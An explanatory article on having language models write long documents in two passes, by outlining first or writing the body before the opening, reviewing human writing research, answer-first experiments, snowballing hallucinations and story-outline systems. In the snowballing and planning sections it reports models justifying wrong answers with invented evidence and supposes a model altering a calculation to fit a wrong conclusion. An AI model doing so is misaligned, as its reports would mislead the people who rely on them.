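# Outline-first and body-first generation: writing a document in two passes with a language model

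## The order in which people write and the order in which language models write

Outline-first and body-first generation are two ways to have a language model write a long document in more than one pass. In outline-first generation, the model writes a plan and then expands it into the document. In body-first generation, it writes the main sections, then writes or rewrites the opening with those sections as input. In one-pass generation, the simpler alternative, the model writes the whole document in a single call, in reading order, starting with the title.

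A scientist usually knows what her results section contains before she settles the wording of her abstract, but a language model working in one pass has to write its conclusions before any of the text that supports them. The case for a second pass starts from this difference. Front matter is the text that comes first and previews what follows, such as a title, abstract, introduction or the lead of a news story. The body is the sections that carry the evidence, argument or events. When a model writes the front matter first, the rest of the document has to support claims that the model made before working out the body, a constraint called front-matter commitment.

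### How a language model produces text

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop, called autoregressive generation, repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The loop never changes earlier tokens, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

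In symbols, a text x consists of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on up to the last, and the model gives the whole text the probability

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The bar means "given", and the product runs over every position t. Suppose a model gives "It" a probability of 0.02 as the first token of a text, "rained" 0.05 after "It", and "today" 0.1 after "It rained". The probability of the three tokens together is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand.

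The formula is the chain rule of probability, and it places no limit on what kind of text a model can represent. Nor does the chain rule favour reading order. Write f for the front matter of a document and b for its body. Then

p(f, b) = p(f) · p(b | f) = p(b) · p(f | b)

and a perfect model would produce the same range of documents whether it started with the opening or with the body. Real models are not perfect, and the two routes ask them for different things. To get p(f) right, a model has to weigh every body that could follow the opening, since p(f) is the sum of p(f, b) over all possible b. No model carries out that sum; it makes an estimate from patterns in its training text. To get p(f | b) right, the model has one particular body to read. A finished body also comes close to fixing its own summary, while a summary leaves open an enormous number of bodies. Still, body-first generation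 removes only part of the difficulty. The body itself comes out front to back, so its early sections commit the model about the later ones.

The training text doesn't show how it was written. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, pointed out that much of the writing on the internet took people hours or days. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had to predict it in about 200 serial steps, his rough guess at the number of layers in the network. The training objective rewards a model for predicting on the fly the lines of a rap battle that a person may have spent an hour writing. Yudkowsky was writing about thinking time and did not discuss revision or the order of sections, but the point extends to both. A published abstract doesn't show that its author wrote it last. It is at the top of the page, so a model that learns from the page in reading order has to predict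 the figures in the abstract before it reaches the results they came from.

Commenters disputed the essay's larger conclusion, that predicting text is harder than being a human. One called a step in the reasoning invalid but accepted that the task keeps rewarding abilities above the human level. This dispute does not affect the observation about time. Developers also train models in other ways. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* cites fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (which uses people's ratings of the output). Such training can greatly change what an autoregressive model writes, but the model still produces tokens one at a time and in order.

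The limit on serial steps applies separately to each token. By the time a model has written two thousand tokens of body text, it has run through its layers two thousand times, and it can read back what it wrote. Writing a plan or a draft therefore lets the model do more computation before it has to settle on an opening.

### The order people use

The most detailed advice on writing order for human writers comes from software engineering. In *Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers*, Verdecchia and Bogner (2025) recommend starting with the results, then writing the discussion while the results are fresh, rather than working straight through from abstract to conclusion. The study design, approach, threats to validity, background and related work come next, followed by the introduction, conclusion and abstract, in that order.

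Much of this order is flexible. Verdecchia and Bogner let the study design and the results come in either order, and they mark several of the middle sections as independent of order. They are firmer about the discussion, introduction and abstract. The discussion has to follow the results. The introduction should ideally wait until the paper's contributions are stable, and the abstract until the key points of every section are final, when the writer can condense each major section into a few sentences. This advice comes from experience, and Verdecchia and Bogner call their own primer opinionated. Alpcan (2019), in *A Template and Suggestions for Writing Easy-to-Read Research Articles*, acknowledges that writing the abstract at the very end may look paradoxical, but also recommends it because by then the authors should have a clear idea of what their paper is about.

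Students already seem to write the abstract after the body. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ALens*, surveyed 164 people, most of them at bachelor's level, before building a tool to train novice researchers in writing abstracts. They report that 82.96% wrote the abstract after the main body. That figure is less precise than it looks, because no whole number of people out of 164 gives that percentage, and the paper elsewhere counts 139 who wrote the abstract after "the introduction or body", which is a looser condition. Since 39 respondents had no experience of academic writing, the 139 must include at least 14 people who were presumably describing what they would do. In follow-up interviews, 10 of 11 students reported writing the abstract late. The survey supports the claim that most respondents write the abstract after the body, but not a much more precise one.

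Of the 125 students with academic experience, 47 referred to the full text while writing, 45 to the body and 29 to the introduction. An abstract condensed from the introduction can match it perfectly and still disagree with the results, because the introduction is also front matter. Writing the abstract late helps only if the writer goes back to the part of the paper that contains the evidence.

Writing the body first also has a drawback for people, who forget details by the time they write the introduction. One 21-year-old interviewee, whose introductions cover many experimental methods, told Cheng and colleagues that he always had to work out again how those methods related to one another. Nearly half of the survey's respondents found it hard to fit all the key points into the space. A model with the finished body in its input does not have to recall it from weeks ago, but it does have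 to process all those tokens again.

Some teachers recommend the opposite order, at least to begin with. Keller (2024), in *Scientific Writing*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, says that writing the abstract before the paper is sometimes a good strategy because it helps with planning the argument and deciding what to focus on. Keller also advises rewriting the abstract completely once the paper is finished. The early abstract therefore serves as a plan, and the final one is still written last, as the abstract-last school recommends.

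In the technical report *Organize First or Write First?* (1991), the cognitive psychologist Lansman compares the outline that schools teach with "freewriting", in which the writer puts down sentences quickly, without editing, and extracts the main points afterwards. Writers who organise first expand a short list into a long text, while those who write first condense a long, messy text into a shorter one. Lansman complains that outlines turn writing into filling cubbyholes. An idea that fits no heading gets rejected, or jotted down somewhere, and is often lost. An outline also presupposes that the writer's knowledge comes in separable parts, when on a new topic it may be more like a web. Lansman and her colleagues once tried to outline eight well-organised magazine articles and could not agree even on the top-level headings of any of them.

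Lansman's sceptical colleagues replied that freewriting only adds a stage before the usual outline, since the writer still ends up composing text to fit a structure. She conceded much of this. To address it, she suggested freewriting again on each narrower topic, though she doubted that this helps much with the methods section of the tenth experiment in a series. She also said she had no hard evidence for her preference. A proper trial, she imagined, would have twenty psychologists practise one strategy or the other for a couple of years, but she did not expect anyone to run it.

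A writer can outline first and still write the front matter last. The same software-engineering primer that puts the abstract tenth in its writing order warns inexperienced writers against improvising the content of a section. It suggests writing a bullet point for each argument and turning each bullet into a paragraph once the flow is right.

### What an outline does for a human writer

Researchers have run experiments on outlines, unlike abstracts. The psychologist Ronald Kellogg did most of the early ones, starting from the limits of attention and working memory. A writer has to plan ideas, turn them into sentences (psychologists call this "translating") and review the result. Kellogg (1986) suggested that making an outline before starting, on paper or in the head, might reduce the demands on attention and working memory.

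In *Writing Performance*, Kellogg (1987) had college students write letters, and varied whether they prepared a written outline and whether their first draft was rough or polished. Outlining improved the quality of the letters and increased the time students spent translating ideas into text, but it did not make them more efficient overall. Writing a rough draft first changed when students reviewed their work but did not affect quality or efficiency. In a survey of science and engineering faculty, those who used written outlines more often were more productive writers, while the use of polished drafts was unrelated to productivity. The survey result is a correlation, and productive people may just be more likely to make outlines.

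*Attentional Overload And Writing Performance* (Kellogg, 1988) followed up with two experiments that looked more closely at attention. Writers reported at intervals which process they were engaged in, and reaction times on a secondary task measured their effort. In the first experiment, as in the earlier work, judges rated documents higher when the writer had prepared a written outline, and rough drafting brought no benefit. In the second, a mental outline raised quality as much as a written one did, so Kellogg concluded that the written outline was not serving as an external memory aid. Both kinds of outline let writers concentrate their time on translating ideas into text, though the effort they put into it did not change.

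That leaves two explanations for the benefit. The outline may help because it puts the ideas into a good order, or because it finishes the planning early and leaves attention free for writing sentences. Later work, such as Kellogg's *Competition for working memory among writing processes* (2001), kept the attention explanation plausible. But in *Effects of planning strategies on writing dynamics and final texts*, Limpo and Alves (2018) note that the 1988 study never tested statistically whether the shift in attention was related to the gain in quality. They also cite a 1990 study by Kellogg in which clustering, a way of planning without any hierarchy, failed to improve the text, a result that favours the ordering explanation.

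Their own experiment also supports it. They randomly assigned 63 Portuguese psychology undergraduates to three groups of 21 and asked them to write a persuasive essay on initiation rites for first-year students, a contentious topic in Portuguese universities. One group first spent ten minutes filling in a sheet with boxes for premise, arguments, counter-arguments and conclusion. Another spent ten minutes listing ideas on a blank page. The third did an unrelated memory task. Everyone then wrote for 15 to 25 minutes, and a beep about every half-minute prompted them to report whether they were planning, translating or revising.

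Only the structured plan increased the number of argumentative elements, the persuasiveness and the overall quality of the essays, although students who made a plain list spent about the same time planning. Planning changed how writers divided their attention, but Limpo and Alves found no sign that these changes accounted for the better essays. With 21 students per group and one short essay each, they could easily have missed a modest link. This limited evidence suggests that the plan's structure is what improved the essays.

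How much of the human evidence carries over to language models may depend on why outlining helps. A model need not share a benefit that comes from relieving a crowded working memory, but a good order of ideas might help any writer, human or machine. Limpo and Alves add that outlines do not always help people either. Highly structured plans may not suit writers who prefer to plan as they go, short pieces that need little preparation, or topics on which the writer has no clear ideas yet.

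There is experimental evidence that outlines help, but none of these experiments compares an abstract written last with one written first. The belief that openings should be written last is based on experienced writers' advice, common practice, and the reasoning that a writer can't accurately summarise a text that doesn't exist yet.

### Write-last quality

Write-last quality is a standard for openings, based on what an opening gains when its author writes it after the body. An opening meets the standard if it agrees with the body, covers the body's main points, and claims no more than the body supports. The first two criteria resemble ordinary writing advice. Keller, following a textbook by Michael Alley, tells students that an abstract should contain the paper's most important points and should only include material that occurs elsewhere in the paper.

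Suppose the body of a medical report says that a drug lowered blood pressure by 4 points in a trial with 40 adults and had no measurable effect in 35 children. An abstract that gives the reduction as 6 points fails on agreement. One that reports the adults correctly but leaves out the children fails on coverage. One that says the drug lowers blood pressure in patients of all ages fails on strength of claim and also contradicts the body. An abstract can also overstate the result when every number is right, for example by calling the drug a proven treatment on the basis of 40 people.

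An abstract that says only "we report a trial of a blood-pressure drug" contradicts nothing and overclaims nothing, but it is nearly useless because it covers almost none of what the trial found. Including every finding raises the risk of error, since each additional claim could be wrong. Because a writer can improve one of these by making another worse, any test of a writing method has to measure contradiction, overclaiming and coverage together.

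The definition leaves out much of what readers want from an opening, such as a lively first sentence, explanations of unfamiliar terms and a sensible length, because an author can manage these without having seen the body. The final wording must come from a person or model that had the finished body available and used it, but earlier drafts can be written at any time. An author who follows Keller, writing an abstract early and replacing it at the end, can therefore meet the standard just as well as one who writes the abstract last. Having the finished body available doesn't guarantee success, since people who write their abstracts last still make mistakes in them.

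## What goes wrong when the opening is written first

The probability of an opening is the sum of its joint probabilities with every body that could follow it. A perfect model would lose nothing by writing the opening first, but a real model has to approximate that sum while generating the few tokens that state the opening's claim.

In an invented example, a model writes a report for a bakery on whether leasing or buying a delivery van is cheaper. The model picks the cheaper option 60% of the time when it answers immediately and 95% of the time when it writes out the calculation first. If the report begins with its conclusion, the opening is right only 60% of the time, because the model writes it before the calculation.

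An outline helps only if it contains the calculation. Headings such as "Cost of leasing" and "Cost of buying" don't show which cost is lower, so the opening is still right only 60% of the time. If the model does the arithmetic in the outline and copies the result into the opening, the opening is right 95% of the time. Visible or hidden reasoning that a model writes before the document can have the same effect.

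With body-first generation, the model has to find the result in a finished report and state it correctly. If it reports a correct result faithfully 98% of the time, the opening is right in 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, of reports. The two-point difference from the outline figure comes from the assumptions, since a model could also miscopy a result from its outline.

The example is small enough to do the sum over bodies by hand. In 95% of the possible bodies the calculation is correct, and in 5% it is wrong. With only two options, an opening that misreports a wrong calculation gives the right answer by accident, so the total is

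p(right opening) = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.932

A model that could do this sum internally would identify the cheaper option 93% of the time before writing the body. The model in the example does so 60% of the time, so guessing lowers its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

For some questions, there is a theoretical reason why a model that answers in a single step has to guess. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Merrill and Sabharwal on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, a transformer with limited numerical precision cannot work out in a single step whether a series of flights connects two cities on a large enough map. A model that writes out the route as it goes can use more than one step. The bakery's sums are much easier, but a model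 can guess badly at easy sums too.

### Answering before reasoning

The 60% and 95% are made up, but researchers have measured the same two quantities on short problems. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models a few worked examples with the reasoning before the answer. Large models then reasoned the same way on new problems and got more of them right. One possible explanation was that the examples only helped the model draw on relevant knowledge. If so, the reasoning should help just as much after the answer.

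The test used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved. The school maths problems come from the GSM8K collection. In the coin task, the model reads who flipped a coin and who didn't, and decides whether the coin is still heads up. In the letters task, it joins the last letters of the words in a name.

| Task | Answer only | Answer, then reasoning | Reasoning, then answer |
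|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 6.5 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| Coin flips | 49.0 | 50.2 | 99.6 |
| Last letters | 5.8 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 59.5 | 63.0 | 85.8 |

Reasoning written after the answer helped little or not at all. On coin flips, LaMDA's accuracy fell from near-perfect to chance when the answer came before the reasoning. LaMDA dates from 2022 and its scores are outdated, but the comparison is unusually clean because only the position of the reasoning changed.

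Wei and colleagues also had LaMDA answer after writing a row of dots as long as the equation it would have needed. It solved 6.4% of the school maths problems, no better than with no dots, so extra tokens were not enough without the working in them. A document's opening rarely starts with its main claim. The model may first write a title and two sentences of background, which gives it more computation, but that text may contain no more of the working than the dots did.

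The damage depends on how good the model's immediate answer is. PaLM 540B, a larger Google model, solved 94.1% of one-step problems with or without reasoning, but reasoning before answering raised its score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. An opening that repeats a conclusion already in the prompt is probably like the one-step problems, so putting the conclusion first is less risky when the user supplies finished results than when the model has to work them out as it writes.

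In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of the test that is closer to writing a report. They built 1,000 problems in which a model has to find three or four numbers scattered through a passage of about 1,000 tokens and put them into a formula. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, got 91.8% right when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it had to answer first. Yu and colleagues note that people often ask for the answer first on purpose, as in the pyramid principle, a rule of business writing that puts conclusions before arguments because readers find that easier.

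The researchers compared Qwen with masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and first fill in the tokens they are most confident about, wherever those are. These models can therefore fill in the reasoning first even when the answer has to appear above it. On the same problems, the score of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, fell from 69.0% to 57.3% when the answer had to come first, a relative drop of 17% against Qwen's 68%. (The paper's abstract and conclusion give maximum drops of 14% and 4%, which don't match this result.) When the researchers made LLaDA fill its blanks from left to right, the relative drop grew to 26%. The freedom to delay the answer therefore explains part of the difference between the two models, but most of the difference remains when both work from left to right.

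Diffusion models sometimes fix the final answer before the reasoning that appears ahead of it on the page, according to *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026). In one experiment, the researchers reserved a single position for the answer to a four-option question and made the model fill it later than it otherwise would. In all three models they tested, this gave higher accuracy than delaying a reasoning token by the same amount.

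### Bodies that bend and bodies that contradict

Suppose the model writes 100 van reports with the conclusion first, and 40 of them open with the wrong answer. In those 40, the model has to write the calculation after it has already stated a conclusion that the calculation doesn't support.

Suppose a model writes 100 reports, each starting with the opening, and 40 of the openings state the wrong conclusion. The model may change the body to fit the opening, for example by leaving out insurance so that leasing comes out cheaper, as the opening stated. If it always does this, all 100 reports are consistent, but 40 are wrong. Alternatively, the model may do the calculation independently of the opening and get it right 95% of the time. The body then contradicts the opening in 38 of the 40 reports with wrong openings and in 3 of the 60 with correct ones.

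A check that compares each opening with its body would catch all 41 contradictions and none of the 40 bent reports. The bent reports would also meet the standard of write-last quality, which compares an opening only with the text below it. Contradictions look worse on the page, but an editor can use them to find the problem.

A model that commits to an early mistake can go on to make further mistakes that it would not otherwise have made. Zhang and colleagues gave this problem its usual name, snowballing. They tested it with three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. Another asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. In the third, the model read a list of 12 flights and had to say whether they connected two cities. GPT-4 began its reply with Yes or No 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT,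 then running GPT-3.5, did so 98.40% of the time. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%, and both models gave a justification for every wrong answer.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime, it wrongly answered no and offered 13 × 745 as proof, though that product is 9685. They then asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, and GPT-4 correctly answered no. They repeated this kind of check across all three sets. With the earlier wrong answer no longer in the session, GPT-4 recognised 87.03% of its own false claims and ChatGPT recognised 67.37%.

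The accuracy figures need careful interpretation because every question within a set had the same right answer. A model biased towards the other answer would score far below the 50% expected from random guessing, as GPT-4 did. The recognition figures have a similar weakness. The claims being tested were false, so the right reply was normally no, and a model biased towards answering no would score well without recognising the errors. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4 wrongly answered yes to most of the senator and flight questions, but a matching set of true claims would have made them more convincing.

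Sampling tokens more randomly did not help, but asking the models to think step by step before answering helped a great deal. They then answered every senator question correctly and had error rates of at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors contained a snowballed claim. In one reply about flights, ChatGPT miscounted the routes out of a city and then invented a flight to make up the number. The same could happen in body-first generation, where an error in an early section can cause errors in later ones, just as an error in the opening can. Zhang and colleagues suspected that snowballing also occurs in longer, open-ended text, but they did not test it.

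*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) includes a reply whose body contradicts its opening. The question was whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, opened with "Short answer: Walk", reasoned through the situation and finished by telling the user to drive. Jo describes the reasoning as a rationalisation of the answer already given, but that is hard to accept for this reply, because the reasoning reaches the opposite conclusion.

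The reply came from a single manual test. In the controlled trials, with extended thinking off, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given a ten-line prompt that asked for structured reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a 60-line prompt for an interview-coaching app, which also told the model to lead with specifics, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo attributes the failures to the order of conclusion and reasoning. But the long prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and asked for most answers in 30 to 60 words, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of order.

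The contradiction wasn't typical either. In the condition that scored zero, no reply mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so nothing in those replies conflicted with the advice to walk. In the other condition, five replies mentioned this requirement without clearly recommending driving. The test put only one question to one model, but it shows that a 2026 model can still contradict its own first line when it answers before reasoning.

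### When a model settles on an answer

Two papers from May 2026 look more closely at the moment a model commits to an answer. Both study short answers or answers chosen from a fixed list, so their findings apply only indirectly to documents.

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that gave a wrong answer had also assigned substantial probability to the right one. They added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a correct answer. In one case, where the correct answer was St Basil's Cathedral, these tokens had a combined probability of 0.501, split between different spellings and alternative names. The most likely of them, "Saint", had only 0.244, while "Mos", which began a wrong answer, had 0.312. The software picked the single most likely token, so the model gave the wrong answer.

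Across nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers were cases where the model gave a correct beginning a probability of at least 0.2, and this share rose with model size. In roughly 80% of these cases, the model began with a correct token and went wrong afterwards, as when the answer was Adam Smith and it wrote Adam Levine. A high probability on "Adam" doesn't show that the model was close to writing "Smith", so the overall share doesn't establish that large models often commit to a wrong answer when they are close to the right one. The clearer cases, in which the first token was wrong, made up between 2.9% and 10.2% of all wrong answers.

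Among those clearer cases, the probability of the wrong first token rose with size from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen models trained to follow instructions, but stayed near 0.30 in models of the same sizes without that training. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction training makes large models commit more sharply, whether they are right or wrong. Their test of "long-form" text used single-sentence answers, but if the pattern also holds for longer texts, a bigger model would make fewer mistakes in its openings and state the remaining ones with more confidence.

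Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, looked at replies in which the answer comes last. They gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and asked for a few lines of working followed by a verdict. At every token they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible verdicts:

δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

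The model counted as committed from the first point where δ favoured the eventual verdict by at least 2 (about 88% confidence) and stayed on that side until the verdict appeared. In the four main conditions, the model committed on average 17 to 31 tokens before a reader could have seen the verdict.

In the even-or-odd task, the model settled on its answer after roughly 26 tokens and stated it after about 43, so more than half of the reply came before it settled. In a task that asked which of two sums was larger, it settled after about five tokens. It answered every even-or-odd question correctly and 84% of the comparisons. Settling too soon does not seem to explain the wrong comparisons, because the average lead between settling and stating the answer was shorter for them than for the right ones, at about 19 tokens against 31 overall.

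The measure, δ, tracks the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer is true. The researchers could raise or lower δ by altering the model's internal state, but this did not reliably change the verdict, so δ may only reflect the decision without causing it. Still, a model can settle on an answer before it finishes its working, so writing the body first does not guarantee that all of it informs the conclusion. The method also requires listing every possible version of the answer in advance, which nobody can do for a report's opening because it makes several claims in free wording.

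### How far ahead models plan

A model can plan part of a text before writing it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes rhyming couplets. As *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts, the model stores candidate rhyme words well before it needs them, and the rhyme fails when researchers remove those words from its internal state. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it", and the pattern for "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers found patterns like this in about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had failed to plan in the others or their method had missed the planning.

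*What's the plan?* (2026) divides such planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model forms an internal representation of a planned word, which helps produce that word later. In backward planning, the planned word influences the words in between so that they lead up to it. The paper reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Other work finds less planning. Researchers can sometimes read a coming rhyme from a model's internal state, but the model may not be using that information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore sets a stricter test, in which researchers replace the state with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme and check whether the output changes to match. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a similar kind of interference changed the rhymes of the larger Qwen-3 models, those with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But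 when the researchers kept the words written under interference and then stopped interfering, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the test used only couplets that the models had rhymed successfully, but it still suggests that these models aimed at a rhyme without doing much to prepare for it in the preceding words.

The planning observed in these studies covers short distances, whereas the abstract of a 5,000-word paper has to anticipate results thousands of tokens away. A couplet requires the model to look ahead by one line. In a programming example from *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, a model about to write a function that builds the largest number from some digits was already preparing to sort them, and it took a different approach when the researchers suppressed that preparation. How far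 ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used artificial languages, in which a model's early computation related mainly to the next few tokens, and path-finding problems, in which it carried more information about later steps.

A rhyme also differs from a conclusion in that the model is free to choose it, and a choice such as "rabbit" can't be false. Path-finding is closer to writing an accurate opening, because the right route depends on a map that the model did not choose. Similarly, which van is cheaper depends on the bakery's costs, not on what the model wrote first. A model that settled on the wrong van and wrote towards it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote towards its rhymes, could produce a smooth and consistent report with a calculation altered to support the wrong choice.

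## Writing an outline and expanding it into a story or article

A language model can write a plan for a whole document and reread it at every later step, whereas its silent planning may cover only a line of verse. One call to the model produces the plan, and further calls turn its items into full text, a step called expansion. Researchers developed the method mostly on fiction, where a plan can be dull or badly structured but can hardly be false, and later applied it to encyclopedia articles and answers to factual questions.

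### The general form

Write z for the plan and x for the finished text. The probability of the text is

p(x) = Σ_z p(z) · p(x | z)

where the sum runs over every plan that could lead to x. Nobody has to compute this sum in order to write something. The model draws one plan from p(z) and then draws a text from p(x | z).

Training does run into the sum, because it has to score a given story under all the plans that might have produced it. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2019), in *Strategies for Structuring Story Generation*, got round this by using software to extract a single plan, z*, from each human-written story. They then trained one model to write z* and another to write the story from it. Leaving the other plans out of the sum can only make the total smaller, so

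−log p(x) ≤ −log p(z*) − log p(x | z*)

and training that lowers the right-hand side lowers a ceiling on the left. Later systems mostly skip this training. They ask a general-purpose model for an outline and then ask for the text.

A language model can write an outline and then expand it, in the hope that each step is easier to get right than the whole text at once. A perfect model would gain nothing from the outline, just as it would lose nothing by writing the opening before the body.

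Long texts usually need several expansion calls. If the plan has n items and xᵢ is the text for item i, then

p(x | z) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | z, cᵢ)

where cᵢ stands for whatever earlier text the call for item i can read. A system can give each call everything written so far, or it can leave cᵢ empty and run all the calls at the same time. Some systems also show each call only part of z. The designs below differ mainly in what they put into the plan and what they let each call read.

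### Premises and storylines

The simplest plan is a single sentence. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, collected 303,358 stories that Reddit users had written in response to short prompts, such as "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest". The prompts average 28 words and the stories 734. They trained one network to write a prompt, which served as the story's premise, and another to write a story from it.

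Early versions of the story network made little use of the premise, because predicting the next word from nearby words is much easier than working out how the premise bears on it. To correct this, Fan and colleagues froze a trained network and trained a second one on top of it, which could improve only by learning what the first had missed. Judges then matched stories with their premises 7% more accurately. Later systems have also repeatedly drifted from the plan while expanding it.

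In the main human test, five judges read each of 400 pairs of stories. One story in each pair was written from a generated premise and the other without a premise. The judges preferred the story with a premise 67.32% of the time. However, those stories came from the improved network, while the stories without a premise came from a plain language model with a different architecture, so the result is only weak evidence that planning itself helps.

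*Plan-and-Write* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) plans each five-sentence story with a storyline of five words, one for each sentence. In one training story, "The Bike Accident", a girl sneaks rides on her sister's bike, gets nervous on a hill and crashes. Its storyline is "Carrie, bike, sneak, nervous, leg".

The system has two versions. With a fixed storyline, the planner reads only the title and writes all five words. The writer then reads the title, its own earlier sentences and the complete storyline, so it has the plan for the ending from the start. With an extended storyline, planning and writing alternate. The planner reads the title, the story so far and the previous storyline word before it adds another word, and the writer turns that word into a sentence. Each new storyline word can therefore depend on what has already happened in the story.

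Human judges compared stories for 300 titles, with five judgments per comparison. Overall, they preferred stories written from the fixed storyline 50.07% of the time and those written from the extended one 30.07%. The gap was similar for coherence (49.47% to 28.27%) and smaller for interest (42.60% to 34.40%). The judges also preferred each version to a counterpart written without a plan, by 40.9% to 34.2% for the fixed storyline and 42.9% to 27.0% for the extended one.

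The fixed storyline won by 20 points against a different kind of plan but by less than 7 against no plan at all, which is a little odd. Some of the 20 points may come from the network rather than the planning, because the extended version uses a different kind of network from the fixed version and both unplanned versions.

A five-word plan is also easy to check. Yao and colleagues wanted to reduce repetition, which is hard to detect in prose, so they banned any word from appearing twice in a storyline.

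The 2019 study by Fan and colleagues compared several kinds of plan by how well a model predicted the plan and then the story given the plan. The scores below are negative log-probabilities, so lower means easier to predict.

| Plan | Writing the plan | Writing the story from it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4.20 | 5.09 |
| Keywords | 6.92 | 4.23 |
| Shortened sentences | 5.05 | 3.64 |
| Verbs with their subjects and objects | 2.72 | 3.95 |

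A summary is fairly easy to write but leaves most of the difficulty to the expansion. Shortened sentences are harder to write but easier to expand, because they already contain much of the story. Keywords are the hardest plan to write, since the important words in a story are often rare. The list of actions has the lowest score for the plan and nearly the lowest for the story, though its regular format also makes its tokens easier to predict. The scores must be averages per token, since the total for a whole story would run into the thousands, so adding the two columns would not give a fair ranking.

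The full system wrote the actions first, then a story with placeholders for the characters, and finally the names. Judges preferred its stories to those of the 2018 network about 60% of the time when both systems started from the same human-written prompt. The judges read at most 200 words of each story, so the test gives little evidence of whether a plan can keep a long text coherent.

### Outlines for longer stories

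*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) produced stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, without training it to plan. Given a premise, the model wrote a one-sentence setting, up to three characters with descriptions, and a three-point outline. It then wrote four 256-token passages for each point.

GPT-3's prompt could not hold the whole story, so the software assembled a new prompt for every passage. It started with the parts of the premise, setting and character descriptions that seemed most relevant. Next came the outline points for earlier sections, a summary of a few recent passages, the current outline point and the full text of the immediately preceding passage. This list does not include later outline points, so GPT-3, unlike the writer with a fixed storyline, generated each passage without direct access to the plan for the rest of the story.

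GPT-3 produced several candidates for each passage. Smaller models, trained on human stories, ranked the candidates by how well they continued the previous passage and how closely they matched the outline point. An editing step then checked each new passage for contradictions against a running list of facts about each character, such as age and occupation. Comparing every pair of statements in the story would have flagged too many false contradictions.

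For comparison, GPT-3 wrote stories of similar length in 256-token steps, without an outline. Readers judged 60.0% of the Re3 stories to have a coherent plot, against 45.7% of the GPT-3 stories, and 64.0% to be relevant to the premise, against 44.0%. They also thought people had written 83.3% of the Re3 stories, against 74.0%. The difference in interest, 54.3% to 45.0%, was not statistically significant. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on human stories, readers found almost as many of its stories without an outline interesting as Re3's, 52.7% to 53.7%, but its scores were still 11 points lower on coherence and 16 lower on relevance.

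The prompt for the version without an outline held the premise followed by the story so far. Whenever this exceeded 768 tokens, the software cut text from the beginning, so the premise would have been lost first. Part of the gain in relevance may therefore come from reminding GPT-3 of the premise. Kellogg concluded that a written outline did not serve his students as an external memory, but it clearly did for a model with such a small prompt. Current models can read far more text at once, so they need this help much less.

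Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *DOC*, went further by dividing the outline into several levels of detail and adding a controller that steers each passage towards the item it is supposed to cover. They describe this as moving the creative burden from drafting to planning. Human readers rated a larger share of stories well than with Re3, by 22.5 percentage points for plot coherence, 28.2 for relevance to the outline and 20.7 for interest. The largest gain is unsurprising because the controller directly targets relevance to the outline. The gain in interest is more striking because Re3 had not clearly improved on plain GPT-3 there. The comparison changed the outline and the controller together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

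*STORYTELLER* (2025) describes a similar but stricter arrangement, in which the model has to follow fixed plot points in each block of text. The model also reads the block from the preceding chapter, which helps keep the style consistent.

### Longer output

*LongWriter* (2024) reported that models that could read 100,000 tokens struggled to write even 2,000 words. Their fine-tuning data contained too few long outputs, so they tended to stop early.

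AgentWrite, a method from the same paper, works around this tendency by splitting a long task into subtasks, with a word budget for each paragraph, so that no single call has to produce a very long text. With this method, existing models produced coherent texts of more than 20,000 words.

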